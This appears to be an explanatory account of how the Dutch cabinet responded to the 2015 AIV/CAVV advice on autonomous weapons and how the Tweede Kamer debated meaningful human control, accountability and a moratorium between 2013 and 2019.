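# The Dutch government's response to the 2015 advice on autonomous weapons, and the debate in parliament

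## What did the advisers recommend in 2015, and what did the cabinet accept?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself after people have deployed it. The Dutch cabinet based its policy on these weapons largely on the advice of two standing bodies: the AIV, its Advisory Council on International Affairs, and the CAVV, a committee of experts on public international law. In their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2015), they advised that the armed forces use autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control, which means that people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of a weapon. The cabinet adopted that standard on 4 March 2016. It also rejected fully autonomous weapons, which lack such control, and declined to back a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing or using them. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the directly elected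 lower house of parliament, contested parts of this position between 2015 and 2020.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, and non-governmental organisations joined forces in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. States took up the discussion under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, as the cabinet noted in a 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, so a few unwilling states can hold up a new rule. Experts met there in May 2014 and April 2015 but could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons.

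### The advisers, the ministers and parliament

Two acts of March 1998 established the advisory bodies. The AIV advises the government and both chambers of parliament on international affairs, including human rights, peace and security (*Wet op de Adviesraad internationale vraagstukken*, Staatsblad, 1998). The CAVV advises them on international law (*Wet op de Commissie van advies inzake volkenrechtelijke vraagstukken*, Staatsblad, 1998). For the 2015 report they formed a joint committee of eight, led by Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant-general. The committee consulted four outside experts, including one from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty banning killer robots.

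Under the framework act on advisory bodies (Eerste Kamer, *Kaderwet adviescolleges*), a minister who has asked for advice on policy must give both chambers of parliament a position on it within three months or explain the delay. The resulting letter, called a cabinet response, tells parliament which parts of the advice the ministers accept. Bert Koenders, minister of Foreign Affairs, and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, minister of Defence, sent their response, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2016), more than four months after the advice.

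Any member of the Tweede Kamer who wants something different can propose a motion during a debate, according to the House of Representatives' *MPs' rights*. Colleagues must second the motion, and the vote follows at a later sitting. A motion usually "requests the Government" to do something, according to the House of Representatives' *The right to propose motions*. Ministers give members their opinion of the motion before the vote. An adopted motion carries political weight but does not legally bind ministers. If members adopt a motion that the cabinet has advised against on its substance, the practice is for the cabinet to report back as soon as possible on how it is acting on the request, according to a letter on the Tweede Kamer's website (2024).

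### What the government asked

The government already had a position of sorts. In November 2013 it had told parliament that the Dutch armed forces were not developing autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so, and that every weapon must meet the demands of international law. On 7 April 2015 Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert sent the advisers five questions:

1. What part can autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions in other weapons, play in military action now and later?
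2. Will people account differently for the use of these weapons, given the ethical issues, and can meaningful human control or another concept help here?
3. The CAVV had concluded in 2013, in its advice on armed drones, that the same law governs every weapon, autonomous or not. Does the new debate give reason to add to that view or change it?
4. What do the advisers think of Heyns's call for a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons?
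5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

In the Dutch text of AIV and CAVV's *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015), the second question uses the term meaningful human *intervention*, but the advisers answered in terms of *control*. The difference matters because their definition of an autonomous weapon covers only weapons whose attacks people can no longer intervene in.

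### The working definition

AIV and CAVV wrote their own definition of an autonomous weapon because there was no agreed international one. Under their definition, people decide to deploy the weapon, which then independently selects and attacks targets that match preprogrammed features. No human can stop the attack once it is under way. The cabinet adopted this definition in its response.

The advisers called selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon, a term they took from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Only a weapon that performs both functions itself counts as autonomous. Refuelling itself in mid-air does not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon.

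The preprogrammed features determine the type of target but not the individual target. One of the few weapons in service in 2015 that met the definition was the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that searches a set area for a set time and attacks enemy radar installations there. Its operators do not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one.

A person first decides to send the weapon. The advisers stressed that people also choose the target type, the area and the duration, and that the weapon only carries out their rules in response to its sensors. The last human decision to use force therefore comes earlier than it does for a rifleman or a fighter pilot. A commander has to judge beforehand how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether civilians may be present.

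The final element, that nobody can stop the attack, separates the Harpy from systems that the Dutch armed forces had used for years. The Goalkeeper, which defends ships against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence system can also select and engage individual targets, but operators supervise them and can shut them down. In the usual jargon, the human is "on the loop" of a Goalkeeper and "out of the loop" of a Harpy. A human who chooses the target for a guided missile is "in the loop". AIV and CAVV conceded that a Goalkeeper operator may not have time to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to switch the system off afterwards. The Goalkeeper still falls outside their definition, which is therefore narrower than the everyday meaning of "autonomous weapon".

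### Autonomous and fully autonomous

The most important distinction for policy was between autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and fully autonomous weapons. A Harpy belongs to the first, permitted category if people use it properly. The advisers reasoned that even when the weapon alone selects and attacks a target (the "narrow loop"), humans still play a decisive part in the "wider loop", the whole targeting process from setting the goal of an attack to assessing its effects. The main dispute about the Dutch position became whether such distant control is enough.

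Following the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, AIV and CAVV set conditions for meaningful control. People must make informed and conscious decisions, and they must have adequate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. The weapon must be designed and tested for realistic use by trained people. Under these conditions, an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, knowing nothing else, does not exercise meaningful control.

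A fully autonomous weapon would put people "beyond the wider loop". It would run the entire targeting process, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of its own deployment, perhaps by rules it had taught itself. No such weapon existed, and the advisers thought one unlikely within the next few decades. They could not see why a state would want one. They were less sure that human control would last, because growing complexity, or systems that rewrite their own rules, might gradually erode it even if nobody set out to build such a weapon.

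The advisers found existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons under human control. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can contain. A weapon does not fall into any of these groups just because it is autonomous, so lawyers must assess each weapon separately. Each use must also respect distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage) and precaution. AIV and CAVV did not expect machines to make such judgements on their own within ten years, at least in most situations. The people who deploy the weapons remain responsible for meeting these requirements.

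The advisers expected few responsible uses of autonomous weapons overall. They thought the legal requirements would be easiest to meet at sea, under water, in the air and in thinly populated areas. In police work, lethal force by an autonomous weapon would almost always conflict with human rights law. The advisers regarded meaningful human control as a standard that follows from existing law and military practice, so they saw no need for a new rule, and the ministers agreed.

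Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law permits it. In the Netherlands, a defence ministry committee, the AIRCW, carries out this review and advises the minister. Its members are military personnel and ministry officials.

### Eleven recommendations and the replies

The ministers said the advice supported and added to existing policy, and they rejected none of its eleven recommendations. They promised much more in some replies than in others.

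| No. | Recommendation of the AIV and CAVV | Reply of the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give autonomous weapons a role in a modern Dutch force, always under meaningful human control | Agreed; the forces must also be able to defend themselves against such weapons |
| 2 | Distinguish autonomous from fully autonomous weapons | Agreed emphatically; rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance |
| 3 | Stay active in the CCW and in touch with NGOs and scientists | Already doing so, partly by funding research, including work by UNIDIR |
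| 4 | Seek agreement in the CCW on definitions, coordinate in NATO, and read "loop" as the whole targeting process | Agreed that definitions are needed; will keep working on them in the CCW |
| 5 | Promote wider use of Article 36 reviews, more openness about results and more exchange of information | Did so in 2014 and 2015; will continue |
| 6 | Apply Article 36 strictly to purchases, with human control as a benchmark and a key role for the AIRCW | Agreed; will state explicitly that the AIRCW has reviewed the weapon |
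| 7 | Insist on morally responsible engineering in the design phase | Existing policy |
| 8 | Have weapons tested extensively in realistic conditions before purchase | Existing policy |
| 9 | Cover autonomous weapons in the ethics training of military personnel | Training already covers the ethics of using weapons |
| 10 | Work towards an international interpretative guide to existing law | Will propose one in the CCW in April 2016 |
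| 11 | Review the advice after five years | Agreed |

Three of these replies contain a new and checkable commitment. When the ministry acquires a weapon system with autonomous functions, it will state explicitly that the AIRCW has tested the weapon against international law. This promise is broader in scope than the recommendation, because "weapon systems with autonomous functions" includes far more than weapons that meet the working definition. However, the ministers promised only to report that a review had taken place, not to publish its findings. They endorsed the recommendation in general terms but did not explicitly say that the AIRCW would use meaningful human control as its standard.

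AIV and CAVV wanted the interpretative guide to be an educational document that would explain how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and collect good practice, for instance on the place of human control in Article 36 reviews. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert promised to propose it at the next expert meeting in Geneva, in April 2016. Other states would have to agree before anyone could write it, and the ministers had just seen how hard it could be to get agreement. In November 2015 the Netherlands had asked the CCW to set up a formal group of governmental experts to study meaningful human control, among other things, but too few states had supported the idea.

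The five-year review came about because the advisers doubted how long their forecasts would hold. The government requested it in June 2020, in AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), and received AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) in December 2021. During the review, the cabinet wrote to the Tweede Kamer that its position was still based largely on the 2015 advice.

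The ministers promised little new on design, testing and ethics training. They pointed to existing research on the relation between people and machines, including a project at Delft University of Technology on responsibility in the design of combat systems. They wrote that defence personnel and manufacturers already gave testing much attention because weapons were becoming more complex. On ethics, they answered that soldiers already studied the moral questions of using force, that the law already covered many of them, and that each mission had its own rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force. None of these answers included a new requirement specific to autonomous weapons. The fourth recommendation also covered coordination within NATO, which the ministers did not mention.

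### The rejection of fully autonomous weapons

In the letter's firmest sentence, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert rejected the possible development and use of fully autonomous weapons, which did not exist at the time. They argued that a state must comply with international law whenever it deploys a weapon, and that it cannot do so with a fully autonomous weapon. Later in the letter they restated this reason, saying that these weapons lack meaningful human control.

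The ministers did not spell out the steps between those two statements, but the advice contains most of them. To control a weapon, people must be able to anticipate how it will behave in a given situation and explain its behaviour afterwards. A commander who cannot foresee what the weapon will do cannot be certain that it will spare civilians or keep the damage proportionate. AIV and CAVV therefore called it "debatable" whether such a commander could still make a judicious decision to deploy the weapon. The ministers went further and treated this as impossible. They also rejected the development of weapons outside meaningful human control, whereas the advisers had said only that nobody should use them.

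In practice the rejection did little to restrict the armed forces, because it covered only weapons without human control anywhere in the targeting process, and the advisers did not expect any state to want such weapons. The ministers stated this policy in a letter to parliament and did not propose writing it into Dutch law. They also considered an international moratorium unfeasible for the time being.

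### Who answers when an attack goes wrong

The letter also responded to *Mind the Gap*, as the foreign affairs committee of the Tweede Kamer had requested. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic had published this report in April 2015 on what they saw as a lack of accountability for killer robots. They argued that if a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, no individual may be answerable for its mistakes or for violations of the law.

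AIV and CAVV had replied that accountability shifts and does not disappear. It can always be traced to a human act, the decision to deploy, and so it rests mainly with the commander who takes that decision and the person who activates the weapon. They worked through several cases:

- A commander who uses an autonomous weapon in order to commit a war crime is liable as with any other weapon, and the way people programmed it can help to prove intent.
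- A commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk of a war crime is liable for recklessness under Dutch law. Examples are deploying a weapon in surroundings for which nobody designed it, or leaving it to poorly trained operators.
- A commander can answer for subordinates who misuse the weapon. The weapon itself is no subordinate, because the doctrine of command responsibility presupposes someone whom a superior can punish.
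- If the weapon breaks the law because of a hack or a technical fault, the case does not differ in principle from the failure of any other weapon. Using it despite a significant risk of failure may again be reckless.

The state is responsible too, for example if it buys weapons without adequate tests or fails to train its commanders.

The advisers acknowledged that, under the prevailing reading of the International Criminal Court's statute, recklessness is not enough for a conviction there, which would leave a gap in criminal liability at the international level. They argued that every national legal system has some form of liability for recklessness. That helps only where a national prosecutor is willing to act, and the advisers acknowledged that victims who sue a foreign state also face serious obstacles.

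Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert accepted the conclusion without this reservation. They wrote that no accountability gap arises as long as people exercise meaningful control in the wider loop. They added an emphasis on training, which was already a condition for operating the Goalkeeper and the Patriot and would also apply to future weapons.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic used "fully autonomous" for weapons with the human out of the loop, and also for weapons with so little supervision that the human is effectively out of the loop. That definition includes the Harpy, which the Dutch ministers considered an autonomous weapon that people can keep under control. The ministers quoted the two organisations' definition but based their answer on their own. Their argument is convincing for a commander who deploys a weapon recklessly, but less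 so for the case that worried the two organisations most, in which everyone has acted with reasonable care and the weapon still kills the wrong people. In that case the state may owe reparation, but nobody can be convicted of a crime. The advisers regarded this as an old problem with all complex weapons. Critics can reply that weapons that choose their own targets will make it more common, and the advisers themselves accepted that the risk of failure grows with complexity.

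## Is human control before launch enough?

The ministers saw no accountability gap because people keep meaningful control in the wider loop, and most of their other conclusions depend on the same reasoning. In April and May 2016, members of the Tweede Kamer asked whether this control is enough when nobody can stop the weapon after launch.

### The six phases of targeting

AIV and CAVV based the wider loop on NATO's procedure for planning and carrying out attacks, which has six phases:

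1. The commander sets the objectives of the operation, which must fit its mandate and the law.
2. Staff determine which persons and objects are military targets and rank them. They also list what nobody may attack, such as hospitals and embassies.
3. Staff match the available weapons to the targets and give the commander options.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces, using detailed estimates of the expected harm to civilians.
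5. Planners work out the mission, allowing as far as possible for unexpected events, and someone activates the weapon.
6. People assess what the attack achieved, what harm it did and whether it complied with the law.

The advisers warned that this is a simplified picture, and that planners often go back and forth between phases.

In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2016), the ministers explained how an autonomous weapon fits this scheme. People first decide on the mandate, rules of engagement, targets, weapon and plan, including precautions. They deploy the weapon at the end of phase five. It then selects and attacks targets within limits that people have programmed, and people assess the effects in phase six. The ministers concluded that selection and attack may in principle be autonomous if there is enough human control before and after,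 and the use of the weapon complies with international law.

The legal argument for this is that the law of armed conflict governs people's decisions. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), the advisers' source for the six phases, argued that no rule requires a weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians or calculate proportionality. An ordinary bomb can do neither. People must judge in which circumstances they can use a particular weapon, and the effects of their decision must be lawful.

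The ministers used "target selection" both for what people do during planning and for what the weapon does after launch, which makes their account harder to follow. Phase six comes too late to protect anyone from the attack being assessed. It helps to establish responsibility and improve later missions, but any control over the attack has to come from the first five phases.

### PvdA and SP: how much may the weapon decide?

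Five parties submitted questions on 22 April 2016, and the ministers answered on 30 May. Four of the parties disputed the cabinet's standard. The liberal VVD, the largest governing party, asked instead about the talks in Geneva and about research.

The Labour Party (PvdA), the VVD's coalition partner, asked whether "autonomous" simply means "without meaningful human control", and whether the debate should instead be about what people must control. Its members noted that most discussions use three categories, in, on and out of the loop, and said the advisers had created extra room by adding a wider loop. They asked whether the definition was too broad and whether people needed more direct influence.

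The ministers answered by going through the six phases. They stressed that their working definition might still change and that experts in the CCW should discuss the wider loop too. They had deliberately chosen a definition that covers some existing weapons, because how people control those weapons can show what control over future ones requires. They did not explain why earlier decisions are enough when the weapon makes the final choice of target. In reply to another PvdA question, they wrote that the limits of meaningful human control are not fixed and depend partly on technology.

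The Socialist Party (SP) asked whether the cabinet's view allowed a machine to decide to kill. Its members wrote that a weapon might stay in the air for a long time, and that changes on the ground might make it necessary to abort the mission. They asked the cabinet to explain where meaningful control ends, if possible with an example.

The ministers replied that they left no room for handing the decision to kill *entirely* to a machine, because a person decides beforehand to deploy the weapon and answers for it afterwards. The word "entirely" matters because the weapon still determines which individual target it hits. The ministers wrote that they could not draw an exact line because every situation is different. A commander who judges the weapon unsuitable, for example because circumstances may change, does not deploy it. The ministers gave no example of a case on either side of the line.

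The lack of an exact boundary is a difficulty for this policy, because the cabinet permits weapons on one side of the boundary and rejects those on the other. It does not make the policy unworkable, since much of the law of armed conflict, including the rule of proportionality, also relies on judgement in context.

The SP also asked whether human control is crucial at the moment a weapon selects and attacks a target. The ministers said no, because weapons that select and attack targets themselves already exist. That is a weak argument, because armed forces' use of such weapons doesn't prove that people control them well enough. The ministers conceded, however, that with the technology of the time, forces could lawfully use such a weapon in very few scenarios.

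When the SP asked for examples of autonomous weapons under sufficient control, the ministers answered that no weapon has meaningful human control built into it. Control depends on how people use the weapon and in what context. They mentioned the Patriot and the Goalkeeper, although neither meets the working definition, because operators can switch them off. In their request to AIV and CAVV, the ministers had explained that operators let these systems work more automatically when a threat is serious and leaves little time to react. Both systems defend against specific threats in relatively simple surroundings. The ministers told the PvdA that the Netherlands owned no weapon that met the definition and had no plans to acquire one.

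### D66 and PAX: what if the situation changes?

The social-liberal party D66 supported meaningful human control but asked the ministers to respond to criticism from PAX. In its first reaction to the advice, PAX (2015) had called the wider loop a "loophole", arguing that it places control so early in the process that nobody has meaningful control over selecting and attacking targets.

PAX's *Killer robots*, a policy brief of April 2016, contains a fuller version of the argument. PAX asked who would limit the programmed criteria. Might a weapon search a street, a city or a whole country, and for an hour or a month? Might it attack everyone in uniform, or all men over sixteen? Even an attack that meets the legal requirements at the planning stage may no longer do so when it takes place. PAX gave three examples:

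- An enemy tank drives into a populated area.
- Fleeing civilians come close to the target.
- Enemy troops surrender, after which nobody may attack them.

PAX concluded that people must have control at the moment of selection and attack.

The ministers answered that the commander must take such changes into account before launch. One of the criteria is whether there are enough safeguards to minimize the risk to civilians, even when circumstances change quickly. The ministers repeated that few scenarios would therefore be lawful.

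This is a serious answer to part of the objection, because foreseeable change becomes a reason not to launch. AIV and CAVV also wrote that human control is stronger when the weapon has a limited task, a stable environment, a short deployment and little freedom to move. They cited a warning from the British organisation Article 36 that a weapon that recognises vehicles by their shape and heat might attack a school bus in a populated area. Programmers can prepare a weapon for some changes. According to the advisers, a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea, in a zone closed to civilians, can recognise raised arms as surrender and then holds its fire. A moving battle in a town is far less predictable, and no commander can anticipate every change.

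D66 also pointed out that planners may work with incomplete or incorrect intelligence. Its members asked whether people must always be able to intervene while the weapon is in use, and whether Article 36 reviews and the rules of engagement should require this. The ministers again said no. Their definition assumed that nobody can intervene after launch. They added that the review of such a weapon must look specifically at whether people would still have meaningful control in the wider loop. In March they had not explicitly committed the AIRCW to that standard.

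AIV and CAVV had already argued against a general duty to keep the ability to intervene. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. The advisers replied that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to redirect or abort an attack. This is a good argument against demanding perfect control. But a catapult's stone lands within seconds, roughly where somebody aimed it, so the argument is less convincing for a weapon that searches for hours.

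PAX also argued on moral grounds that people should not leave decisions over life and death to a machine, even if autonomous weapons could comply with the law. D66 asked whether it is ethically justifiable to kill people without the direct involvement of another person. The ministers saw no ethical problem as long as people make a considered decision to deploy the weapon and remain accountable. They added that "not problematic" does not mean "always good", and that forces should be very reluctant to use highly autonomous weapons. Better planning cannot settle this disagreement, because PAX objects to leaving such decisions to a machine at all.

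### GroenLinks and the ICRC: is supervision necessary?

The green party GroenLinks wanted the cabinet to insist on at least "on the loop" control, in which a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. Its members also asked whether the cabinet accepted more autonomy than the ICRC advised.

The ministers replied that the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon was comparable to theirs and that both wanted human control at all times. They also quoted an ICRC statement that it was still unclear whether control during development and deployment is "sufficient to overcome minimal or no human control" while the weapon is operating. PAX had written that the ICRC advised keeping control over selection and attack, but the quoted statement supports the ministers' more cautious reading that the ICRC had not yet decided whether such control is necessary in principle.

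The ministers said they understood the ICRC's reservation. They agreed that the use of highly autonomous weapons must have limits, and that using them in unpredictable or fast-changing situations carries great risks. But they did not require supervision. Their answer covers the situations in which a commander should not launch the weapon, but it does not resolve the ICRC's doubt about the remaining situations, in which the weapon operates without supervision after careful planning.

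GroenLinks then asked about weapons that attack several times, or that fight an entire war according to a preset process that people evaluate only afterwards. The ministers could not imagine either happening without meaningful human control. They saw no essential difference between several attacks by one weapon and one attack each by several weapons, and they required meaningful human control over every attack. They did not explain how this works when a single launch leads to attacks hours apart, or how long a commander's original assessment remains valid. GroenLinks also asked whether a weapon might go on fighting after the people responsible no longer supported the attack. The ministers answered only that accountability would not change.

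Opinion outside parliament was also divided. According to AIV and CAVV, Heyns, who had called for the moratorium, thought in 2015 that assessing an attack in advance for a limited area and time might be a useful interpretation of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for ICRAC, called the Dutch approach overly permissive because it places control with commanders at the planning stage. They also criticised the search for a single formula for every weapon and use, because such formulas tend to be too permissive or too restrictive. The cabinet's insistence on considering context avoids some of that problem, but its minimum requirement does not include supervision in any context.

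The cabinet conceded that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully only in very limited scenarios. This reassured critics only temporarily, because it depended on the technology of 2016. Sari (2026), in a working paper from the University of Exeter, expects machine learning to lead to autonomous attacks on more kinds of targets in more kinds of environments. If the technology lets commanders meet the legal requirements more often, the cabinet's standard will permit more uses without a change in policy.

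### An illustrative case

In an invented case, an unmanned aircraft searches an area of twenty by twenty kilometres for six hours. People have programmed it to attack a certain type of armoured vehicle, and nobody can recall it. Reconnaissance shows no civilians in the area at launch. Three hours later, a group of refugees stops beside a vehicle of that type. The aircraft detects the vehicle and attacks.

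Under the cabinet's test, whether the launch was wrong depends on what the commander knew and could have foreseen, so the lack of a recall function does not make it wrong. If a refugee route ran nearby, or the front was moving, a six-hour search was probably too long, and the commander should have chosen a shorter one, a smaller area or another weapon. If the area was remote and the commander had good reason to expect no civilians, the launch could count as being under meaningful human control even though refugees died. Investigators would examine the attack afterwards, but nobody could have prevented it once the refugees arrived.

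The aircraft fails the GroenLinks test because nobody can stop it after takeoff. With a video link and an abort button, it could pass. The refugees would then have a better chance of surviving, if the operator noticed them in time.

The aircraft also fails the PAX test, because no person controls it when it selects and attacks the vehicle. An abort button might not be enough for PAX, which wants a person to take the final decision or at least have meaningful control over it. An operator with two seconds to react to an alarm would hardly meet that standard. An operator who saw the vehicle and its surroundings and had time to decide could hold fire.

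The stricter tests have a military disadvantage. According to AIV and CAVV, one advantage of autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communication is difficult or impossible. A force that always needs a working link loses that advantage, and an enemy can try to jam the link. The cabinet's test preserves the advantage, but civilians' safety then depends on the commander's forecast.

### Blok and Belhaj in October 2019

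The same disagreement came up again on 3 October 2019, when Stef Blok, by then minister of Foreign Affairs, discussed new weapons with members of the Tweede Kamer. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019), Blok said that fully autonomous weapons, which he described as having no human involvement, were already illegal. He explained that if nobody can intervene once such a weapon is switched on, its users cannot meet the requirements of proportionality and of avoiding civilian casualties.

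Salima Belhaj of D66 objected that the cabinet seemed to value human control at the start of an attack but not afterwards. In her view, this left the weapon to assess the location and the situation on the ground. Blok responded with the example of the Goalkeeper. Once the crew has switched it on, it scans for incoming missiles and selects which to shoot first, because a human is too slow. The person responsible on the ship can switch it off or change its settings at any time. In Blok's view, this also ensured that someone was assessing the surroundings.

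Belhaj replied that the Goalkeeper is defensive and that she was asking about offensive weapons, because the situation may change after the decision to attack. Blok acknowledged the dilemma. He had no example of an offensive weapon at hand and agreed that the question of how people operate the on-off switch on such systems needed further work, partly with the Ministry of Defence.

Blok's explanation does not fit the 2016 definition. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert had used the inability to stop an attack as part of the definition of an *autonomous* weapon, which people may use under meaningful human control. A weapon became *fully* autonomous only if that control was missing in the wider loop. The difference changes the status of the Harpy:

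| Weapon | Under the 2016 definition | In Blok's words in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper, which its operators can switch off | Not an autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous and lawful |
| Harpy, which nobody can stop after launch | Autonomous, permissible under meaningful human control | Fully autonomous and unlawful |
| Weapon that runs the entire targeting process | Fully autonomous, rejected | Fully autonomous and unlawful |

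Taken literally, Blok's standard is close to what GroenLinks had asked for in 2016, and it contradicts the answer to D66 that people need not be able to intervene. But he also said that the Goalkeeper is not fully autonomous because the crew deliberately switches it on. By that criterion the Harpy is not fully autonomous either, since people deliberately launch it. Blok used two tests, which give the same result for the Goalkeeper and opposite results for the Harpy.

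He was speaking in a debate and did not announce a change of policy, so he more likely explained the existing policy imprecisely than set a new standard. The advisers later changed their terminology too. AIV/CAVV (2021) defined fully autonomous systems as those that select and engage specific targets without human involvement. While they were preparing that advice, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that people must always be in the wider loop "as described" in its response of March 2016. It added that this applied to target selection and the use of the weapon as well as to the broader targeting process. On its own, the addition could mean that a person must take part in each selection and attack, but the 2016 policy the cabinet cited allows the weapon to do both without a person.

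## Why did the cabinet refuse a moratorium, and what did the Tweede Kamer ask for?

In 2013 and again in 2015, GroenLinks members asked the cabinet for a moratorium on the development of fully autonomous weapons. The Tweede Kamer voted against it both times. In 2016 and 2019, members asked for international negotiations and binding rules instead.

### The motions of 2013 and 2015

Bram van Ojik of GroenLinks proposed the first motion on 14 November 2013, during the debate on the defence budget. In *Motie van het lid Van Ojik* (2013), he warned that fully autonomous robot weapons could select, attack, wound or kill human targets without human intervention. He saw this as a threat to the right to life and other human rights. He asked the government to follow the call of Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, and impose a moratorium on developing, transferring, introducing and using such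 weapons.

Members rejected the motion on 3 December. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming aangehouden motie begroting Defensie* (2013), six parties supported it: GroenLinks, the SP, D66, the ChristenUnie, the Party for the Animals (PvdD) and the pensioners' party 50PLUS.

Two years later, on 19 November 2015, his party colleague Rik Grashoff repeated the text word for word in *Motie van het lid Grashoff* (2015), about five weeks after the AIV and CAVV had completed their advice. The motion won less support than before. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begroting Buitenlandse Zaken* shows that D66 and the ChristenUnie no longer voted in favour, and neither party gave a reason at the sitting.

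By then Heyns had changed his position. According to Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert's summary, in 2013 he advised states to draw up an international framework and impose a moratorium in the meantime. At the CCW expert meeting in April 2015, he saw growing agreement that meaningful human control separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons. He now concluded that states should be able to develop autonomous weapons under such control, but he called for a ban on fully autonomous ones, which is stricter than a moratorium because it has no end date. Grashoff's motion still cited his 2013 call for a moratorium.

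GroenLinks and the cabinet also meant different things by "fully autonomous". The two motions applied the term to weapons that can select and attack people without human intervention. The cabinet applied it only to weapons without human control anywhere in the targeting process. A weapon that a commander launches after careful planning, and that then searches for enemy soldiers by itself, could be fully autonomous under the motions' definition but not under the cabinet's. GroenLinks therefore wanted to halt some weapons that the cabinet was prepared to permit.

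### The cabinet's arguments

In March 2016 Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert endorsed the advisers' reasons for opposing a moratorium. The AIV and CAVV considered it undesirable because they expected autonomous weapons to remain under meaningful human control for at least ten years, until about 2025. They reasoned that people would have enough opportunity during that time to comply with international law and respect human dignity, so the technology would be neither unlawful nor unethical. Designers might also find ways to strengthen human control. This argument shows that a halt was not urgent, but it gives little reason to oppose a halt on fully autonomous weapons, because it concerns weapons that people would still control.

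The ministers also considered a moratorium unfeasible. Much of the knowledge behind autonomous weapons is "dual use", with both civilian and military applications, so nobody can draw a sharp line in advance between permitted and forbidden technology. They asked what a moratorium would apply to. Political support was also lacking, with only five of the 121 member states in favour at the most recent CCW meeting.

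In their written answers to the Tweede Kamer in May 2016, the ministers added two objections. They expected restrictive measures to have little effect and to harm civilian work on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and systems for health care and banking. They also feared that starting talks from restrictions would damage the dialogue on human control, because states still disagreed about so much. This second objection is a plausible diplomatic judgement in a forum that decides by consensus, but it lets the states least willing to accept restrictions determine what others may propose.

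The SP asked whether the cabinet was knowingly taking the risk that the technology would soon be too advanced to stop. The PvdA understood the arguments against a moratorium but worried that a review after five years might come too late. The ministers answered that they would follow developments, respond in time and change their position if necessary, but they did not say what developments would make a change necessary.

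### Rejecting a weapon without supporting a halt

The cabinet could reject fully autonomous weapons in advance and refuse a moratorium on them without, strictly speaking, contradicting itself. Ministers can reject a weapon as national policy and still doubt that an international moratorium would work, because a moratorium needs a shared definition, enough participants and preferably some way to check compliance. The ministers also told the Tweede Kamer that Dutch diplomacy aimed to prevent anyone from ever developing or using fully autonomous weapons.

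The cabinet's reasons do not fit easily with its own policy. If nobody can separate forbidden technology from permitted technology, it is unclear what the cabinet ruled out when it rejected the development of these weapons. States could also use meaningful human control as a starting point for the text of a moratorium if the concept is clear enough for the AIRCW to use in a weapons review. The lack of support made an agreement unlikely, but the Netherlands could still have become the sixth state in favour.

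The GroenLinks motions by Van Ojik and Grashoff asked the Dutch government to impose a moratorium whether or not other states joined, so the international obstacles are not a full answer to them. A national moratorium would have had almost no effect on the armed forces under the cabinet's narrow definition, since the cabinet did not want such weapons anyway. But the definition in the motions would have ruled out weapons for which the cabinet saw a possible future role.

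GroenLinks objected that feasibility should not determine whether a moratorium is desirable. The advisers had argued the two points separately, but the ministers treated them as one in their reply to D66. They first repeated that a moratorium was unfeasible and then wrote that, "put differently", they did not consider one desirable for the next five years. An agreement can be worth pursuing even if it is not yet feasible. The ministers kept working towards an agreed definition of human control, for example, although states were far from one.

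One of the ministers' supporting claims also proved wrong. In March, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert had written that the ICRC agreed that a moratorium was unfeasible at the time. The Netherlands Red Cross then told the cabinet that the ICRC had made no statement about feasibility and had asked states to examine the legal and ethical questions further. The ministers passed this on to the Tweede Kamer in May. They could still quote the ICRC's 2015 statement that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium", but they could no longer cite its reticence as evidence that a moratorium could not work.

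### The comparison with chemical weapons

GroenLinks members questioned the dual-use argument by pointing to chemical weapons, which states have banned even though they also depend on technology and components with civilian uses. They asked whether the cabinet agreed that the same considerations applied to chemical weapons.

The ministers accepted that chemical weapons and lethal autonomous weapons both involve dual-use technology, but called the two subjects completely different. Chemical weapons had existed for decades, and making them takes relatively simple technology, mostly equipment and chemicals. Their production mainly concerns the pharmaceutical and chemical industries. Lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and much of the technology is software, which is far harder to bring under export controls. Carmakers, airlines, hospitals and banks all use increasingly autonomous systems.

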